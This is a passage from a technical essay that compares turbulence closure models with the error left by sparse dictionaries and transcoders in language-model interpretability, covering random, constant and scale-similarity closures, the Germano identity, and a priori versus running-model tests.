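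The skip path improves the reported loss, but it creates a risk for safety work because information about deception could pass through it without activating any feature. In Gemma 2 2B, W_skip has about 5.3 million entries and no labels. Paulo and colleagues leave the interpretation of the skip path to future work. Until someone interprets it, its output should be counted as unexplained.

**A random draw.** The last option is to add a random vector with the same average and covariance as real errors. This restores the activation's usual length, which may keep later layers within their normal range, but it moves the activation further from its true value. If the random vector is independent of the true error and equally long, the distance from x grows from ‖e‖ to about 1.41‖e‖.

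Lee and Heimersheim did not test this closure's assumption that noise can stand in for a missing error. They found that errors and realistic random changes do similar damage, but they added the random changes to the true activation x, not to c.

### Fitting the toy network

The toy network shows what each closure does with a rare, large effect. The missing term is 0.09 on 999 inputs out of 1,000 and 4 on the remaining one, so the best constant is:

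0.999 × 0.09 + 0.001 × 4 ≈ 0.094

| Closure | Estimate on ordinary inputs (true m = 0.09) | Estimate on rare inputs (true m = 4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Average error | 0 | 0 |
| Rescaled reconstruction, if a averages zero | 0 | 0 |
| Best constant | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| Best linear function of the full activation | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| Random draw | 0.09, or 4 once in 1,000 draws | 0.09, or 4 once in 1,000 draws |

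Like Lilly's constant, this constant gets the average exactly right, but it is wrong by 0.004 on ordinary inputs and by 3.9 on rare ones. A researcher who checked a few hundred typical inputs would find it nearly perfect and miss the rare case that safety work looks for.

The rare inputs account for 99.9% of the constant's mean squared error, so someone who looked at where that error came from would find them. Minimizing the average absolute error instead of the squared error gives a constant of 0.09. That is exactly right on 999 inputs out of 1,000, so the rare inputs have no effect on the fit.

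The linear closure fails even when it has access to the full activation, and therefore to r. Because r is positive as often as it is negative, no multiple of r predicts r². A skip connection would pass r on accurately but would not capture its effect.

The random draw has the right distribution, including the occasional 4, but it almost always assigns the 4 to the wrong input. Its mean squared error is twice the constant's. The random draw is better for estimating how often large effects occur, but it does not show whether a particular prompt has one.

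All these fits also depend on how often the rare inputs occur. If the rare inputs made up half of all inputs, the best constant would be about 2 instead of 0.094.

### Why turbulence researchers turned to random closures

Small eddies can push the same large eddies in many different directions, so a rule that gives one answer for each resolved state can at best give the average push. Some eddy viscosity models therefore add random terms to imitate backscatter.

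The average is less obviously inadequate. Meneveau describes Langford and Moser's result that a closure reproduces all the statistics of the resolved flow if it supplies the correct average force for each complete resolved state.

Wang, Bonev and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic about learned closures in *Coarse Graining with Neural Operators for Simulating Chaotic Systems*. They prove that training returns an average over the full states in the data, and that this average gives poor long-term statistics unless the data already cover the system's long-run behaviour. With that much data, one could compute the statistics directly, without a closure. They also prove that adding memory or randomness does not remove the need for such data.

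The two results seem to differ mainly because of data. Langford and Moser describe what the exact average would achieve, while Wang and colleagues study what is needed to learn it. In Wang and colleagues' turbulence experiment, a learned closure had an error of about 186% in the energy spectrum, compared with 10% for a network that replaced the simulation. But they trained on only about a hundred time steps from one full simulation, while earlier studies of learned closures used thousands of steps from hundreds of simulations.

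Data on ordinary text are easy to get for a language model, but data on rare prompts are still scarce because nobody can sample many of them without first knowing what to look for.

Langford and Moser's guarantee is also for a flow that changes continuously, but a layer changes an activation in one jump. Replacing jumps of different sizes with their average removes the variation among them. In the toy network, one layer raises the variance of a from 1 to about 1.015, but adding the average jump of 0.094 to every input leaves the variance at 1.

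The Sabra model, a simplified model of turbulence, shows what a random closure looks like in practice. It keeps one complex number for each scale of motion, called a shell, and each shell is half the size of the one before. The equation for a shell involves the two nearest shells on each side, so if a simulation stops at some shell, its equations lack two numbers, those of the next two shells.

Domingues Lemos and Santos (2025), in *Statistical machine learning tools for probabilistic closures of turbulence models*, generated the two missing numbers at random. One method trained a neural network to produce samples with the right distribution. The other searched a library of candidate functions for a short equation of motion and added noise:

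dx = f(x) dt + σ dW

The function f is the drift, the predictable part of the motion, and σ dW is a small random kick at each instant. After rescaling the variables, Domingues Lemos and Santos could use the same closure wherever the simulation was cut off. Their results improved on earlier closures of this kind. Other neural networks have been extremely accurate on the same model, but they expect that those would need retraining for each new cutoff.

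Two of their simplifications would be hard to justify for a dictionary. Their equation for the missing shells does not depend on the resolved ones, whereas the readable features at one layer help determine the error at the next. Their samples also do not depend on the system's past, because they could not get their tools to generate samples that did.

### Token paths as drift plus noise

The closest thing to a stochastic closure for a language model is a study by Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of passages of 50 tokens, ran them through a version of GPT-2 with 24 layers, and recorded the last token's activation after each layer. They then described all the paths with one formula:

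x_later = (rotation and stretch) x + w

The rotation and stretch are the same for every passage. The leftover w looked like Gaussian noise with a mean of zero, equally strong in every direction, and its variance grew by about 20% per layer. Simulated paths with random draws of w closely reproduced the cloud of real paths. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models followed the same pattern, but an untrained GPT-2 did not. The Mistral and Llama 3.2 models also showed an unexplained deviation from the pattern at the last layer.

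The study computes the drift from the whole activation, without a dictionary, and its "noise" is whatever a shared linear map fails to predict, including the influence of earlier tokens. But the same question arises of whether we can treat the unexplained part as random.

Treating deviations from the common path as noise apparently works for describing the shape of the cloud, but Sarfati and colleagues suggest that it doesn't work for the meaning of a passage. They note that the real paths are completely deterministic, and propose that the "true meaning" of an activation lies in how it deviates from the common path. If so, their noise term contains most of what an interpretability researcher wants to know.

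Quemy (2026) tested this kind of model more severely in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*. For each token in the vocabulary, he averaged the activations at all positions just before that token, which gave about 25,000 average paths through Pythia-160M. He fitted a drift and a noise term to most of the paths, then started the remaining ones at their true first activation and ran the fitted law through all twelve layers.

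The simulated paths ended up too close together, with only about half the real spread midway through the network. Quemy then stopped drawing fresh noise at every layer and gave each simulated token the full sequence of leftovers from one real token. The spread rose to between 0.93 and 1.19 times the real value over eleven layers, compared with 0.45 to 0.91 for independent draws. Only the final step still shrank the spread. Full sequences probably work better because much of the "noise" is a token's identity, which stays with it from layer to layer.

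The toy network has the same problem. Over ten layers, one input in a thousand gains 40. If we draw r afresh at each layer, about one input in a hundred gains 4.8, and a gain of 40 practically never happens. The average gain is 0.94 in both cases. So independent draws remove the extreme cases even though they have the right distribution at each layer.

A random closure for a network should therefore either draw an error once and keep it, or switch between persistent states. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) uses switching to model how a language model's activations change from sentence to sentence. The drift and noise level both depend on a hidden regime. In the toy network, the regimes would be "ordinary" and "rare".

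Quemy also found that averaging makes the network look simpler than it is. At full width, a linear map could capture all but about 3% of an average path's step, but for individual activations the median share it could not capture was 17%. A linear closure that works well on averages may therefore do much worse on a particular prompt.

### What could act as friction in a network

Friction closures work in fluids partly because of the energy cascade, which has no known counterpart in a network. The length of an activation usually grows with depth as layers add to the residual stream, so it is a poor substitute for energy.

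Normalisation weakly damps old errors. If the residual stream doubles in length, an old error of fixed size contributes half as much to what later layers read. Old readable features shrink by the same factor, so this damping is not specific to the error. *Chaos in reason* (2026) notes that normalisation keeps activations bounded, while attention can amplify small disturbances.

The opposing components that Ahmad and colleagues found are a better candidate, because they counteract a signal roughly in proportion to its strength, as friction would. But other components reinforce the signal.

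To look for friction in m itself, a researcher could compare the length of the next resolved state with and without the error. If the error acts as friction, it should shorten the state on most tokens. If it lengthens the state on nearly as many tokens as it shortens it, a friction closure would fail as eddy viscosity does on backscatter. The toy network is an example of the second case, because adding r² moves a away from zero when a is positive and usually towards zero when a is negative.

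A related test came out negative. When friction and random kicks balance, as they do for a grain of dust settling in a bowl of water, the drift tends to point towards the states where the system spends most of its time. Quemy checked whether layers push tokens towards the densest regions of activation space. They did so for 48% of tokens, compared with 49% when he paired each step with another token's surroundings. The test easily detected the effect in artificial data that had it. This rules out one simple picture of the drift in two small models, but other kinds of damping remain possible.

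A friction closure also relies on small eddies losing the details of how they formed. After breaking up many times, they look much alike in different flows, so one constant can work for many flows. A language model, by contrast, has to carry specific details forward to predict the next word, such as which coffee shop the prompt mentioned. A dictionary is most likely to miss the rarest of these details.

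## Closures that extrapolate from one dictionary size to the next

Closures that use friction, constants or random draws treat the unresolved part of a system as generic. Other closures use the finest resolved details to estimate the slightly finer ones that are unresolved. The equivalent for dictionaries is to measure what a larger dictionary captures that a smaller one misses, and use that to estimate what the larger one still misses.

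### Filtering a flow twice

A fluid filter usually weakens an eddy rather than deleting it. Suppose it reduces eddies of a certain size to 60% of their strength, which removes 40%. Filtering the result again leaves 36% and removes another 24%. Anyone with only the resolved flow can do this second filtering, and what it removes has the same shape as what the first filtering removed. In symbols:

⟨u⟩ − ⟨⟨u⟩⟩ = ⟨u − ⟨u⟩⟩

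The left side needs only the resolved velocity. The right side is a blurred copy of the small eddies.

Bardina, Ferziger and Reynolds (1980), in *Improved Subgrid Scale Models for Large Eddy Simulation*, turned this into a closure for the subgrid stress:

τ ≈ ⟨u⟩⊗⟨u⟩ − ⟨⟨u⟩⟩⊗⟨⟨u⟩⟩

The estimate assumes scale similarity, meaning that the largest unresolved eddies act like the smallest resolved ones. The 1983 report *Improved turbulence models based on large eddy simulation* compared the estimate with exact stresses from two fully resolved simulations. In turbulence with no preferred direction, the correlation was 0.80, compared with 0.24 for Smagorinsky's eddy viscosity. In a sheared flow, the estimate's correlation was again 0.80, while that of Smagorinsky's model fell to 0.05.

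Despite these correlations, the closure removed almost no energy from the large eddies. The multiplier that best matched the energy transfer point by point was close to 1 (0.9 in one flow and 1.2 in the other), but matching the average drain would have required a multiplier of 22 or 25. A closure can therefore get the pattern of energy transfer right and the average wrong, which is the opposite of what eddy viscosity does.

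Bardina and colleagues added the two closures. The mixed model kept the high correlation and removed energy at the right rate. In simulations, it predicted the decay of turbulence about as well as eddy viscosity alone, and it did better on a measure of asymmetry in the velocity gradients. That measure reached the experimental value of −0.4 within a few time steps, while with eddy viscosity alone it was still approaching that value at the end of the simulation. They concluded that the mixed model was better but "the differences are not great". Mixed models have remained in use. *Mixed modeling for large-eddy simulation* (Streher, Silvis and colleagues, 2020) combined Bardina's closure with a newer eddy viscosity and predicted flow through a channel better than with either part alone.

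The correlation of 0.80 turned out to be too high. *On the properties of similarity subgrid-scale models* (Liu, Meneveau and Katz, 1994) tested the closure on measurements of a turbulent water jet. Applying the second filter to the full-detail velocities, as in earlier tests, gave a correlation of 0.85. But a simulation has only the resolved data, and with those the correlation was about 0.55.

They also ran a control on artificial velocity fields, using a similar closure with a wider second filter. The correlation was close to zero on pure noise, about 0.3 on random fields with the same distribution of energy over eddy sizes as turbulence, and almost twice that on the jet. Roughly half of the apparent similarity therefore came from the filter and the energy distribution, not from how turbulence moves.

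Scale similarity also depends on a filter that leaves traces of the eddies it removes. A sharp filter keeps every eddy above a cut-off size at full strength and deletes the rest, so applying it again removes nothing. A wider second filter doesn't help much. Bardina and colleagues report correlations of only 0.13 to 0.29 with sharp filters, although that test kept very few wavelengths. Liu and colleagues also found very low values.

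### Setting the constant from resolved data

Eddy viscosity has a different weakness, in that its constant changes from flow to flow. Smagorinsky's constant had to be 0.20 in one of the 1983 simulations and 0.09 in the sheared one to give the right drain. *A dynamic subgrid-scale eddy viscosity model* (Germano, Piomelli and colleagues, 1990) introduced a way to compute the constant while the simulation runs. The method uses what is now called the Germano identity, an exact relation between the stresses at two filter widths.

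Suppose a small flow has the four values 1, 3, 4 and 8. Averaging them in pairs gives a resolved flow of 2 and 6. The stress in each pair is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which is 5 − 4 = 1 for the first pair and 40 − 36 = 4 for the second, so the average stress is 2.5. Averaging all four values at once gives a mean of 4 and a stress of 22.5 − 16 = 6.5.

Someone who has only the resolved values 2 and 6 can't compute 2.5 or 6.5, but can compute the difference between them. The mean of the squares of 2 and 6 is 20, and the square of their mean is 16. Subtracting gives 4, which equals 6.5 − 2.5.

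The general derivation is just as short. Write v for the resolved velocity ⟨u⟩, and ⟨·⟩₂ for a wider average applied on top of the first. Then:

τ = ⟨u²⟩ − v²

τ₂ = ⟨⟨u²⟩⟩₂ − (⟨v⟩₂)²

τ₂ − ⟨τ⟩₂ = ⟨v²⟩₂ − (⟨v⟩₂)²

The unknown ⟨⟨u²⟩⟩₂ appears in both τ₂ and ⟨τ⟩₂, so it cancels, and only v is left on the right.

The dynamic procedure now assumes that one formula with one constant C describes the stress at both widths, τ = C·a and τ₂ = C·b, where a and b are known functions of the resolved flow. Substituting these into the identity gives:

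C = (⟨v²⟩₂ − (⟨v⟩₂)²) / (b − ⟨a⟩₂)

In three dimensions the stress has several components, so there are more equations than unknowns, and researchers choose C by least squares.

Suppose we guess that the stress in the four-number flow is C times the square of the number of values averaged. Then a is 4, b is 16, and C is 4/12, or one third. The estimated stresses are 1.33 and 5.33, while the true ones are 2.5 and 6.5, so both estimates are too low by 1.17. The errors are equal because the identity constrains only the difference between the two stresses, and any amount missing equally from both estimates cancels when they are subtracted.

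This blind spot matters less in a real fluid. Viscosity smooths the flow at small enough scales, so the subgrid stress must shrink to zero as the filter narrows, as it does in formulas such as Smagorinsky's.

Germano and colleagues used the procedure to closely match full simulations of flow through a channel, including the transition from smooth to turbulent flow. Researchers first attributed its success to scale invariance, the idea that turbulence looks statistically alike at different sizes. Toosi and Larsson (2020), in *An alternative derivation of the Germano identity*, recount that others came to doubt this explanation because the procedure also works near walls and in barely turbulent flows, where scale invariance fails. Toosi and Larsson argue that any mismatch left in the identity directly estimates the closure's error at the wider filter. But their derivation substitutes the filtered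 simulation for the true flow, so it can miss the same errors. For example, the mismatch in the four-number flow is zero even though the error is 1.17.

*A local dynamic model for LES* explains why simulations became unstable when the coefficient C could change sign from place to place. Once C turned negative somewhere, it stayed negative for a long time, and disturbances there grew exponentially.

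A newer approach trains one closure on several conditions at once. In *Approaching the optimal closure*, Agdestein and Sanderse (2026) gave their neural networks an extra input that combines the filter width, the velocity gradients and the viscosity. These networks dissipated energy at the right rate for viscosities and filter widths they had not seen in training, while networks without that input did not. All three of their designs reached the same maximum accuracy, and making the networks larger did not improve it. This was the best accuracy possible using the velocity gradients at a single point, so only different inputs could have improved it.

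### The identity for two dictionaries

The most literal way to apply Bardina's idea is to run one dictionary twice and use what the second pass removes to estimate what the first removed. This works well if the dictionary's only fault is to shrink every activation to nine-tenths, because the first pass removes 0.1x and the second removes 0.09x. But for features it lacks, a dictionary is more like a sharp filter. If a missing feature's direction is perpendicular to all of the dictionary's own, the first pass's output, c, contains no trace of that feature, so the second pass gives no information about it.

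Two dictionaries of different sizes are more informative. Let c_s and c_l be the reconstructions of the same activation x by a small and a large dictionary, and use the same dictionary S_next at the next layer for both. Their missing terms are:

m_s = S_next(F(x)) − S_next(F(c_s))

m_l = S_next(F(x)) − S_next(F(c_l))

Subtracting one from the other gives a counterpart of the Germano identity:

m_s − m_l = S_next(F(c_l)) − S_next(F(c_s))

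The full activation x cancels, so the right side, which we call the gain, depends only on the two reconstructions. It is exact for any pair of dictionaries. The same subtraction works for any number read from the network, such as its probability of refusing a request.

A scale-similarity closure would then estimate m_l as a constant γ times the gain, c_l − c_s. Nobody appears to have tried this, and there is reason to expect it to work poorly. Training leaves a dictionary's error uncorrelated with its own feature strengths. If the small dictionary's features are a subset of the large one's, with the same strengths, then the gain is a weighted sum of the large dictionary's features and is also uncorrelated with the remaining error. The best multiple of the gain for predicting that error is therefore about zero. Scale-similarity closures fail with sharp fluid filters for a similar reason, because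 those filters leave no overlap between large and small scales.

This argument is about the error, and the missing term could behave differently because the next layer is nonlinear. Two vectors with uncorrelated directions can also tend to be large on the same tokens. So the gain may predict the size of the remaining effect, even if it does not predict which features the effect changes.

Anyone who tests this should take the same precautions as Liu and colleagues. The closure should receive only c_s and c_l, never x. The experimenter should also repeat the test on artificial activations with the same covariance as real ones, to measure how much similarity arises without real features.

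### Extrapolating the size of an effect

Suppose that running a network on the reconstruction of a 16,000-feature dictionary lowers its average refusal probability on harmful requests. Switching to a dictionary of 64,000 features recovers 0.06 of the loss, and going on to 256,000 recovers another 0.03. Each fourfold increase recovers half as much as the one before. If this continues, later increases will recover 0.015, 0.0075 and so on, which add up to 0.03. For two gains g₁ and g₂, the general formula is:

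remaining effect = g₂² / (g₁ − g₂) = 0.0009 / 0.03 = 0.03

This is equivalent to assuming that the remaining effect follows a power law, here proportional to n^(−0.5). As in the dynamic procedure, the constant comes from resolved data alone.

Now suppose instead that 0.10 of the effect is out of reach for every dictionary of this kind:

| Features | Effect left out, no floor | Effect left out, floor of 0.10 |
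| --- | --- | --- |
| 16,000 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 64,000 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 256,000 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The gains are 0.06 and 0.03 in both columns, so the formula gives a remainder of 0.03 in both. In the last column, the true remainder is more than four times that. Adding more dictionary sizes would not help, because every gain is a difference in which the floor cancels.

Applying the formula to the FVU, whose total is known, shows how far off it could be. On the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, going from 16,000 to 64,000 features reduces the FVU by about 0.045, and going from 64,000 to 256,000 reduces it by about 0.029. From these gains, the formula predicts a remaining FVU of 0.05, but the curve gives 0.24. The formula misses the curve's constant of 0.186 because the constant cancels from the gains. The missing term is not the FVU, but its floor could also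 be above zero, because dictionaries have no law comparable to the smoothing effect of viscosity that would force it to zero.

Small measurement errors can also change the estimate substantially. If the second gain in the refusal example were 0.04 instead of 0.03, the estimate would rise from 0.03 to 0.08. If it were 0.02, the estimate would fall to 0.01. On a single prompt, the second gain may well be larger than the first, which makes the estimate negative. Averaging over many prompts would steady the estimate, as it does in fluid dynamics, but it would also hide any prompt on which the error matters unusually much.

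*Dynamic Procedure for Filtered Gyrokinetic Simulations* (2011) carried the procedure over from fluids to plasma, and it makes one requirement explicit.

In those plasma simulations, the constant is the same at both filter widths only if both widths lie within a single scaling range. The dictionary version requires a stronger assumption, that the power law holds for all the larger dictionaries that nobody has trained.

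With access to the network, a researcher can avoid the problem by running the next layer on x and computing m_l directly. The extrapolation then serves as a baseline for the error's effect if the error contained only more of what the last increase in dictionary size recovered. If the exact missing term is much larger than this baseline, the error probably contains something else. A researcher could also follow the mixed models by adding a constant fitted to exact missing terms. This would correct the average for a floor, but not the estimate for an unusual prompt.

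### Modelling the error with more dictionary

Instead of extrapolating, one can try to learn the error's contents. A second-stage dictionary takes the first one's error as input, and its output is added to c. The two that Engels and colleagues trained, one on the linear error and one on the nonlinear error, give an idea of how much this recovers. If we multiply the share that each left unexplained by the FVU of its part, and assume that the leftovers are uncorrelated, the combined FVU falls from 0.31 to:

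0.54 × 0.15 + 0.59 × 0.16 ≈ 0.18

That is below the 0.22 of a single dictionary with a million features, but the comparison is unfair because each additional dictionary adds active features and makes the description less sparse. A second stage takes e as its input, which someone with only c does not have, so it is not a closure. It enlarges the resolved state and leaves a smaller error that again needs a closure.

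Domain-specific dictionaries recover more because they cover a narrower range of text. O'Neill and colleagues trained theirs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, totaling about 50 million tokens. These dictionaries explained more variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries and preserved more of the network's next-token performance when spliced in. Their features included "infectious mononucleosis" and "hair cells in the auditory system", while the Gemma Scope features listed for comparison included the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". The medical dictionaries had the advantage of being trained on the kind of text used in the comparison, and nothing suggests that they would do as well on other subjects.

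If a medical dictionary recovers something that general dictionaries approach only slowly as they grow, then part of the apparent floor in the general series comes from the text those dictionaries were trained on and not from the network. Repeating the extrapolation on medical text with both series would help separate the two causes.

Matryoshka dictionaries, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contain several dictionaries in one. The first few thousand features have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger set that includes them, and so on up to the full size. Training minimizes the sum of the errors at all these sizes:

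loss = ‖x − c₁‖² + ‖x − c₂‖² + … + ‖x − c_full‖²

This helps a closure because the sizes are properly nested, as in a fluid where the wider filter acts on the output of the narrower one. Each gain therefore comes from an identifiable set of added features. We should not expect the method to recover more of the activation than an ordinary dictionary of the same size and sparsity, because the ordinary one can use all its features for the last term.

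Separately trained dictionaries lack this property. O'Neill and colleagues cite evidence that two dictionaries with the same data and size, but different random starting points, learn substantially different features. A gain between two sizes therefore mixes the effect of size with the effect of retraining. A simple control is to train two dictionaries of the same size and measure the gain between them. If this gain is often as large as the gain from a fourfold increase in size, individual gains are mostly noise.

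### Feature splitting and new features

Extrapolation is most likely to work when larger dictionaries split the features of smaller ones into more specific features, which researchers have observed and call feature splitting. A small dictionary might have one feature for dogs, a larger one separate features for labradors and poodles, and a still larger one features for particular kinds of labrador. At each size, the error on a sentence about a labrador is the detail the dictionary does not yet distinguish. The error then shrinks gradually but stays on the same tokens, which fits the finding that small and large dictionaries mostly fail on the same ones.

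Feature splitting lets us predict where the remaining error will be and roughly how large, but not its direction. Knowing what separates a labrador from other dogs, for example, does not tell us what separates one labrador from another. A closure based on splitting would therefore resemble a random draw whose size varies from token to token.

Feature absorption complicates this extrapolation. A specific feature can take over part of a general one, so that the general feature stops firing where it should. For example, a feature for words that begin with "s" might stay off on "short" because a feature for that word already encodes its first letter. A larger dictionary can then lose something that the smaller one represented cleanly, and the gain on that token may be negative. The nested training of Matryoshka dictionaries should reduce this, because the general features have to work without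 the specific ones.

Features that are new rather than split are a bigger problem. The experiment by Leask and colleagues showed that larger dictionaries contain such features. If the new features are just rarer, the average can still follow a power law. Suppose the k-th most common feature contributes in proportion to k^(−1.5), and a dictionary of size n learns the n most common ones. The remaining features then contribute about 2n^(−0.5) in total, the same power law as in the refusal example, with no floor.

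But a smooth average can consist of sudden jumps on individual prompts. In the toy network, the missing term on a rare input is 4. Enlarging the dictionary recovers none of it until the dictionary learns a direction for r, and then recovers all of it. If two successive enlargements don't add that direction, the gains are 0 and 0, and the natural extrapolation is 0, although the full 4 is still missing.

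## Testing a closure on stored activations and in a running model

Turbulence researchers test closures in two ways. In an a priori test, they compute the unknown term exactly from full simulation data and check how closely the closure's estimate matches it. In an a posteriori test, they run the reduced simulation with the closure, so that each step starts from the output of the last, and compare the results with the full simulation. They need both tests because a closure can do well on one and badly on the other.

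For a language model, the a priori test uses stored activations. The closure receives the true resolved state c at each layer and has to predict the missing term m. The a posteriori test supplies only the first resolved state. Writing ĉ for the estimated resolved state and m̂ for the closure's estimate, each layer then does the following:

ĉ_next = S_next(F(ĉ)) + m̂(ĉ)

The result becomes the input to the next layer, and so on to the end of the network. Nobody appears to have run this test with a closure for the dictionary error. Running a replacement model without any correction is close to the special case m̂ = 0.

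### How the two tests can disagree

Suppose a closure is off by 0.01 at every layer, always in the same direction. The total mistake after 17 layers depends on what each layer does to the mistakes it inherits:

| Factor by which each layer multiplies an old mistake | Total mistake after 17 layers |
| --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 1.2 | 1.06 |

An a priori test gives the same score in all three cases, because it measures only the new 0.01. The activation plateaus in GPT-2 suggest that networks shrink many small errors, but this may not hold near the states a reduced model produces.

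A closure with memory can score perfectly on stored activations and still fail in a running model. In the toy network, the rule a₂ = 2a₁ − a₀ predicts the readable number exactly on stored activations from the second layer on, even for rare inputs. But if we start a run from a₀ alone, the rule has no a₁. The best available guess for a₁ is a₀ plus the average gain, 0.094, and the rule then repeats that gain at every layer. After ten layers it has added 0.94, while on a rare input the real network has added 40.

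The rule did well in the a priori test only because the stored a₁ already contained the effect of r. Any test of a closure with memory on a language model should therefore include a run that starts at the first layer, where there is no history that could already contain the effect the closure has to predict.

### Accurate closures that made simulations unstable

Most learned closures are fitted a priori, because this requires only stored data. Sanderse and colleagues warn that closures fitted this way can make simulations unstable even when they are accurate. One reason is that they are fitted to states of the full simulation but applied to the slightly different states that the reduced simulation produces.

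Researchers have tried many repairs, such as removing the backscatter that the closure predicts, or adding noise to the training data so that the closure learns to handle imperfect inputs. In one case, a larger training set was enough. Sanderse and colleagues also mention a study in which closures fitted a priori failed to reproduce a system's extreme events, so closures may be unreliable for finding rare failures.

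A short calculation shows how a good fit can coexist with instability. If the velocity is nearly a straight line across the averaging width Δ, its slope determines the subgrid stress:

τ ≈ (Δ²/12) (∂u/∂x)²

The factor Δ²/12 is the variance of positions spread evenly over a width Δ. Now take a two-dimensional flow that stretches at a rate s in one direction and contracts at the same rate in the other. The formula gives a stress of Δ²s²/12 in both directions. The energy transfer is proportional to the stress times the rate of stretching, added over the two directions:

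(Δ²/12) (s² · s − s² · s) = 0

Rotation does not change this, because it raises both stresses equally. This closure therefore never drains energy from the large eddies in two-dimensional incompressible flow, however well it matches the stresses.

Jakhar and colleagues encountered this problem in 2024. They used sparse regression, which builds a short equation from a large library of candidate terms, and it repeatedly produced the formula above. The formula closely matched the exact stresses, but simulations that used it became unstable. They concluded that the search needed physical constraints. In 2026 they presented a stable closure for two-dimensional turbulence, which can also be derived analytically by keeping more terms of the same expansion. The regression found those terms only when it had to match the energy transfer as well as the stress.

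A closure for a language model probably needs a second criterion too. A network has no known counterpart of energy, so the criterion would have to be some other quantity that matters over many layers, such as the next-token loss or a refusal score. A closure could then be fitted jointly to m and to its effect on that quantity.

### Training through the solver

A more direct remedy is to train the closure inside the running simulation. The experimenter runs the reduced simulation for several steps, compares the result with the full simulation, and adjusts the closure to reduce the difference. This requires differentiating the whole solver, not just the closure.

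Sanderse and colleagues explain that using too few steps gives little advantage over a priori training, while using too many requires a lot of computation and can make the derivatives explode or vanish. In a chaotic flow, too many steps also make the target impossible to match, because even a nearly perfect simulation will eventually diverge from the original.

Agdestein (2026), in *Data-driven discrete closure models for large-eddy simulation of incompressible turbulence*, built a solver for this kind of training and then found that he often didn't need it. He tested neural network closures on two-dimensional turbulence with a steady stirring force. An incompressible fluid can't appear or disappear anywhere, and his solver enforces this at every step with a correction called a projection. The solver added the closure's output after the projection in one version of the reduced equations and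 before it in the other, so that the projection also corrected the output.

The closures trained a priori had the lowest a priori errors in every setting. But in the first version, they made the simulation unstable, and at three of the four resolutions they did worse than no closure. Training through 50 steps of the solver reduced the errors, but the simulation was still unstable and worse than without a closure.

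In the second version, a priori training alone gave stable and accurate simulations if the filter also kept the velocity field incompressible, and training through the solver added little. With a filter that did not keep it incompressible, the a priori closure did worse, and training through the solver made up the difference. Agdestein's explanation is that his numerical scheme conserves energy only if the velocity field is incompressible, so a closure that breaks this condition can make energy grow.

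Each training iteration through the solver took roughly 37 to 290 times as long as an a priori one, so it was much faster to fix the equations and the training data first. The equivalent for a dictionary is to fit the closure to the exact term needed in the run. For example, a closure fitted to F(x) − F(c) would have the wrong target, because that difference leaves out what the next dictionary does to both activations.

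### Sorting the measures for dictionaries

Most measures of dictionary quality are a priori, because the dictionary receives activations from the intact network:

| Measure | Input | Type of test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FVU | True activations | A priori |
| A closure's error at the next layer | True activations | A priori |
| Spliced loss at one layer | The true activation at that layer | A priori |
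| Share of a circuit graph that comes from error nodes | True activations | A priori |
| Next-token match of a full replacement model | The model's own earlier outputs | A posteriori |
| Response of a replacement model to a change | A true state, then the model's own outputs | A posteriori |

The spliced loss is a borderline case because it measures an effect on the final output, but the dictionary never processes an activation that it has already altered.

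Ameisen and colleagues report both kinds of test. Their largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features and 235 active per token had an error of 21.7%. These errors are for MLP outputs, so we should not compare them directly with the FVU of a residual-stream dictionary.

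In the a posteriori test, the 18-layer replacement model matched the original model's next token on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts on which the original model's prediction was correct but its confidence was below 80%. This excludes easy tokens, on which the match would probably be higher, so 50% is not an estimate for ordinary text. Still, nobody could have worked out the 50% match from the 11.5% reconstruction error alone.

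Ameisen and colleagues note that the transcoders were trained only on activations from the original model, but the replacement model feeds them activations that its own errors have already changed. The same mismatch destabilises fluid simulations.

They also use two scores to measure the role of error nodes in a circuit graph. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes that does not come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that matter more for the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. This score is stricter because an error node anywhere along a path ends the trace.

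For one example graph, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the completeness score was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score was much lower, at 0.37.

Path length may explain most of it. If 80% of the inputs at each step come from features, then about 0.8ⁿ of the influence survives a trace of n steps. In another example graph, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders:

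0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60

0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40

These are close to the reported scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt. The cross-layer transcoder's advantage may therefore come more from shorter explanations than from smaller errors. Shorter explanations are an improvement only if the network's own computation is equally short.

### What a fixed error can and cannot test

Ameisen and colleagues build a "local replacement model" for a single prompt by adding the recorded errors back as constants and freezing the scaling factors used in normalisation. Its exact match with the original model on that prompt is not evidence that the features explain the prompt, because the constants would produce an exact match with any dictionary, however bad.

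Agdestein ran the same kind of experiment on fluids. He ran a full simulation of Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional relative of the Navier–Stokes equation, alongside a reduced one that was given the exact stress at every step. The two simulations agreed to within rounding error when the formula for the stress included the effects of the coarse grid. The textbook formula leaves those effects out, and it gave an error of about 16% on the coarsest grid when the only filtering came from the grid itself, compared with about 60% with no stress term.

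Such an experiment tests whether the unknown term is defined correctly, not whether anyone can predict it. It would also be a useful first check for a dictionary. If a researcher inserts the exact m at every layer, the run should reproduce every resolved state to within rounding error. If it does not, the set-up contains a mistake.

Agdestein also found that, with an incomplete formula, the reduced simulation drifted away from the full one, while the inserted stress still came from the full simulation. He suggests that this mismatch made the correction less accurate over time and even harmful at the smallest resolved scales.

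The constants in a local replacement model have the same limitation, because they stay fixed even when changing a feature would alter the errors at later layers. In the toy network, the recorded constant on an ordinary input is 0.09. If r doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, the true addition rises to 0.36, but the local model still adds 0.09.

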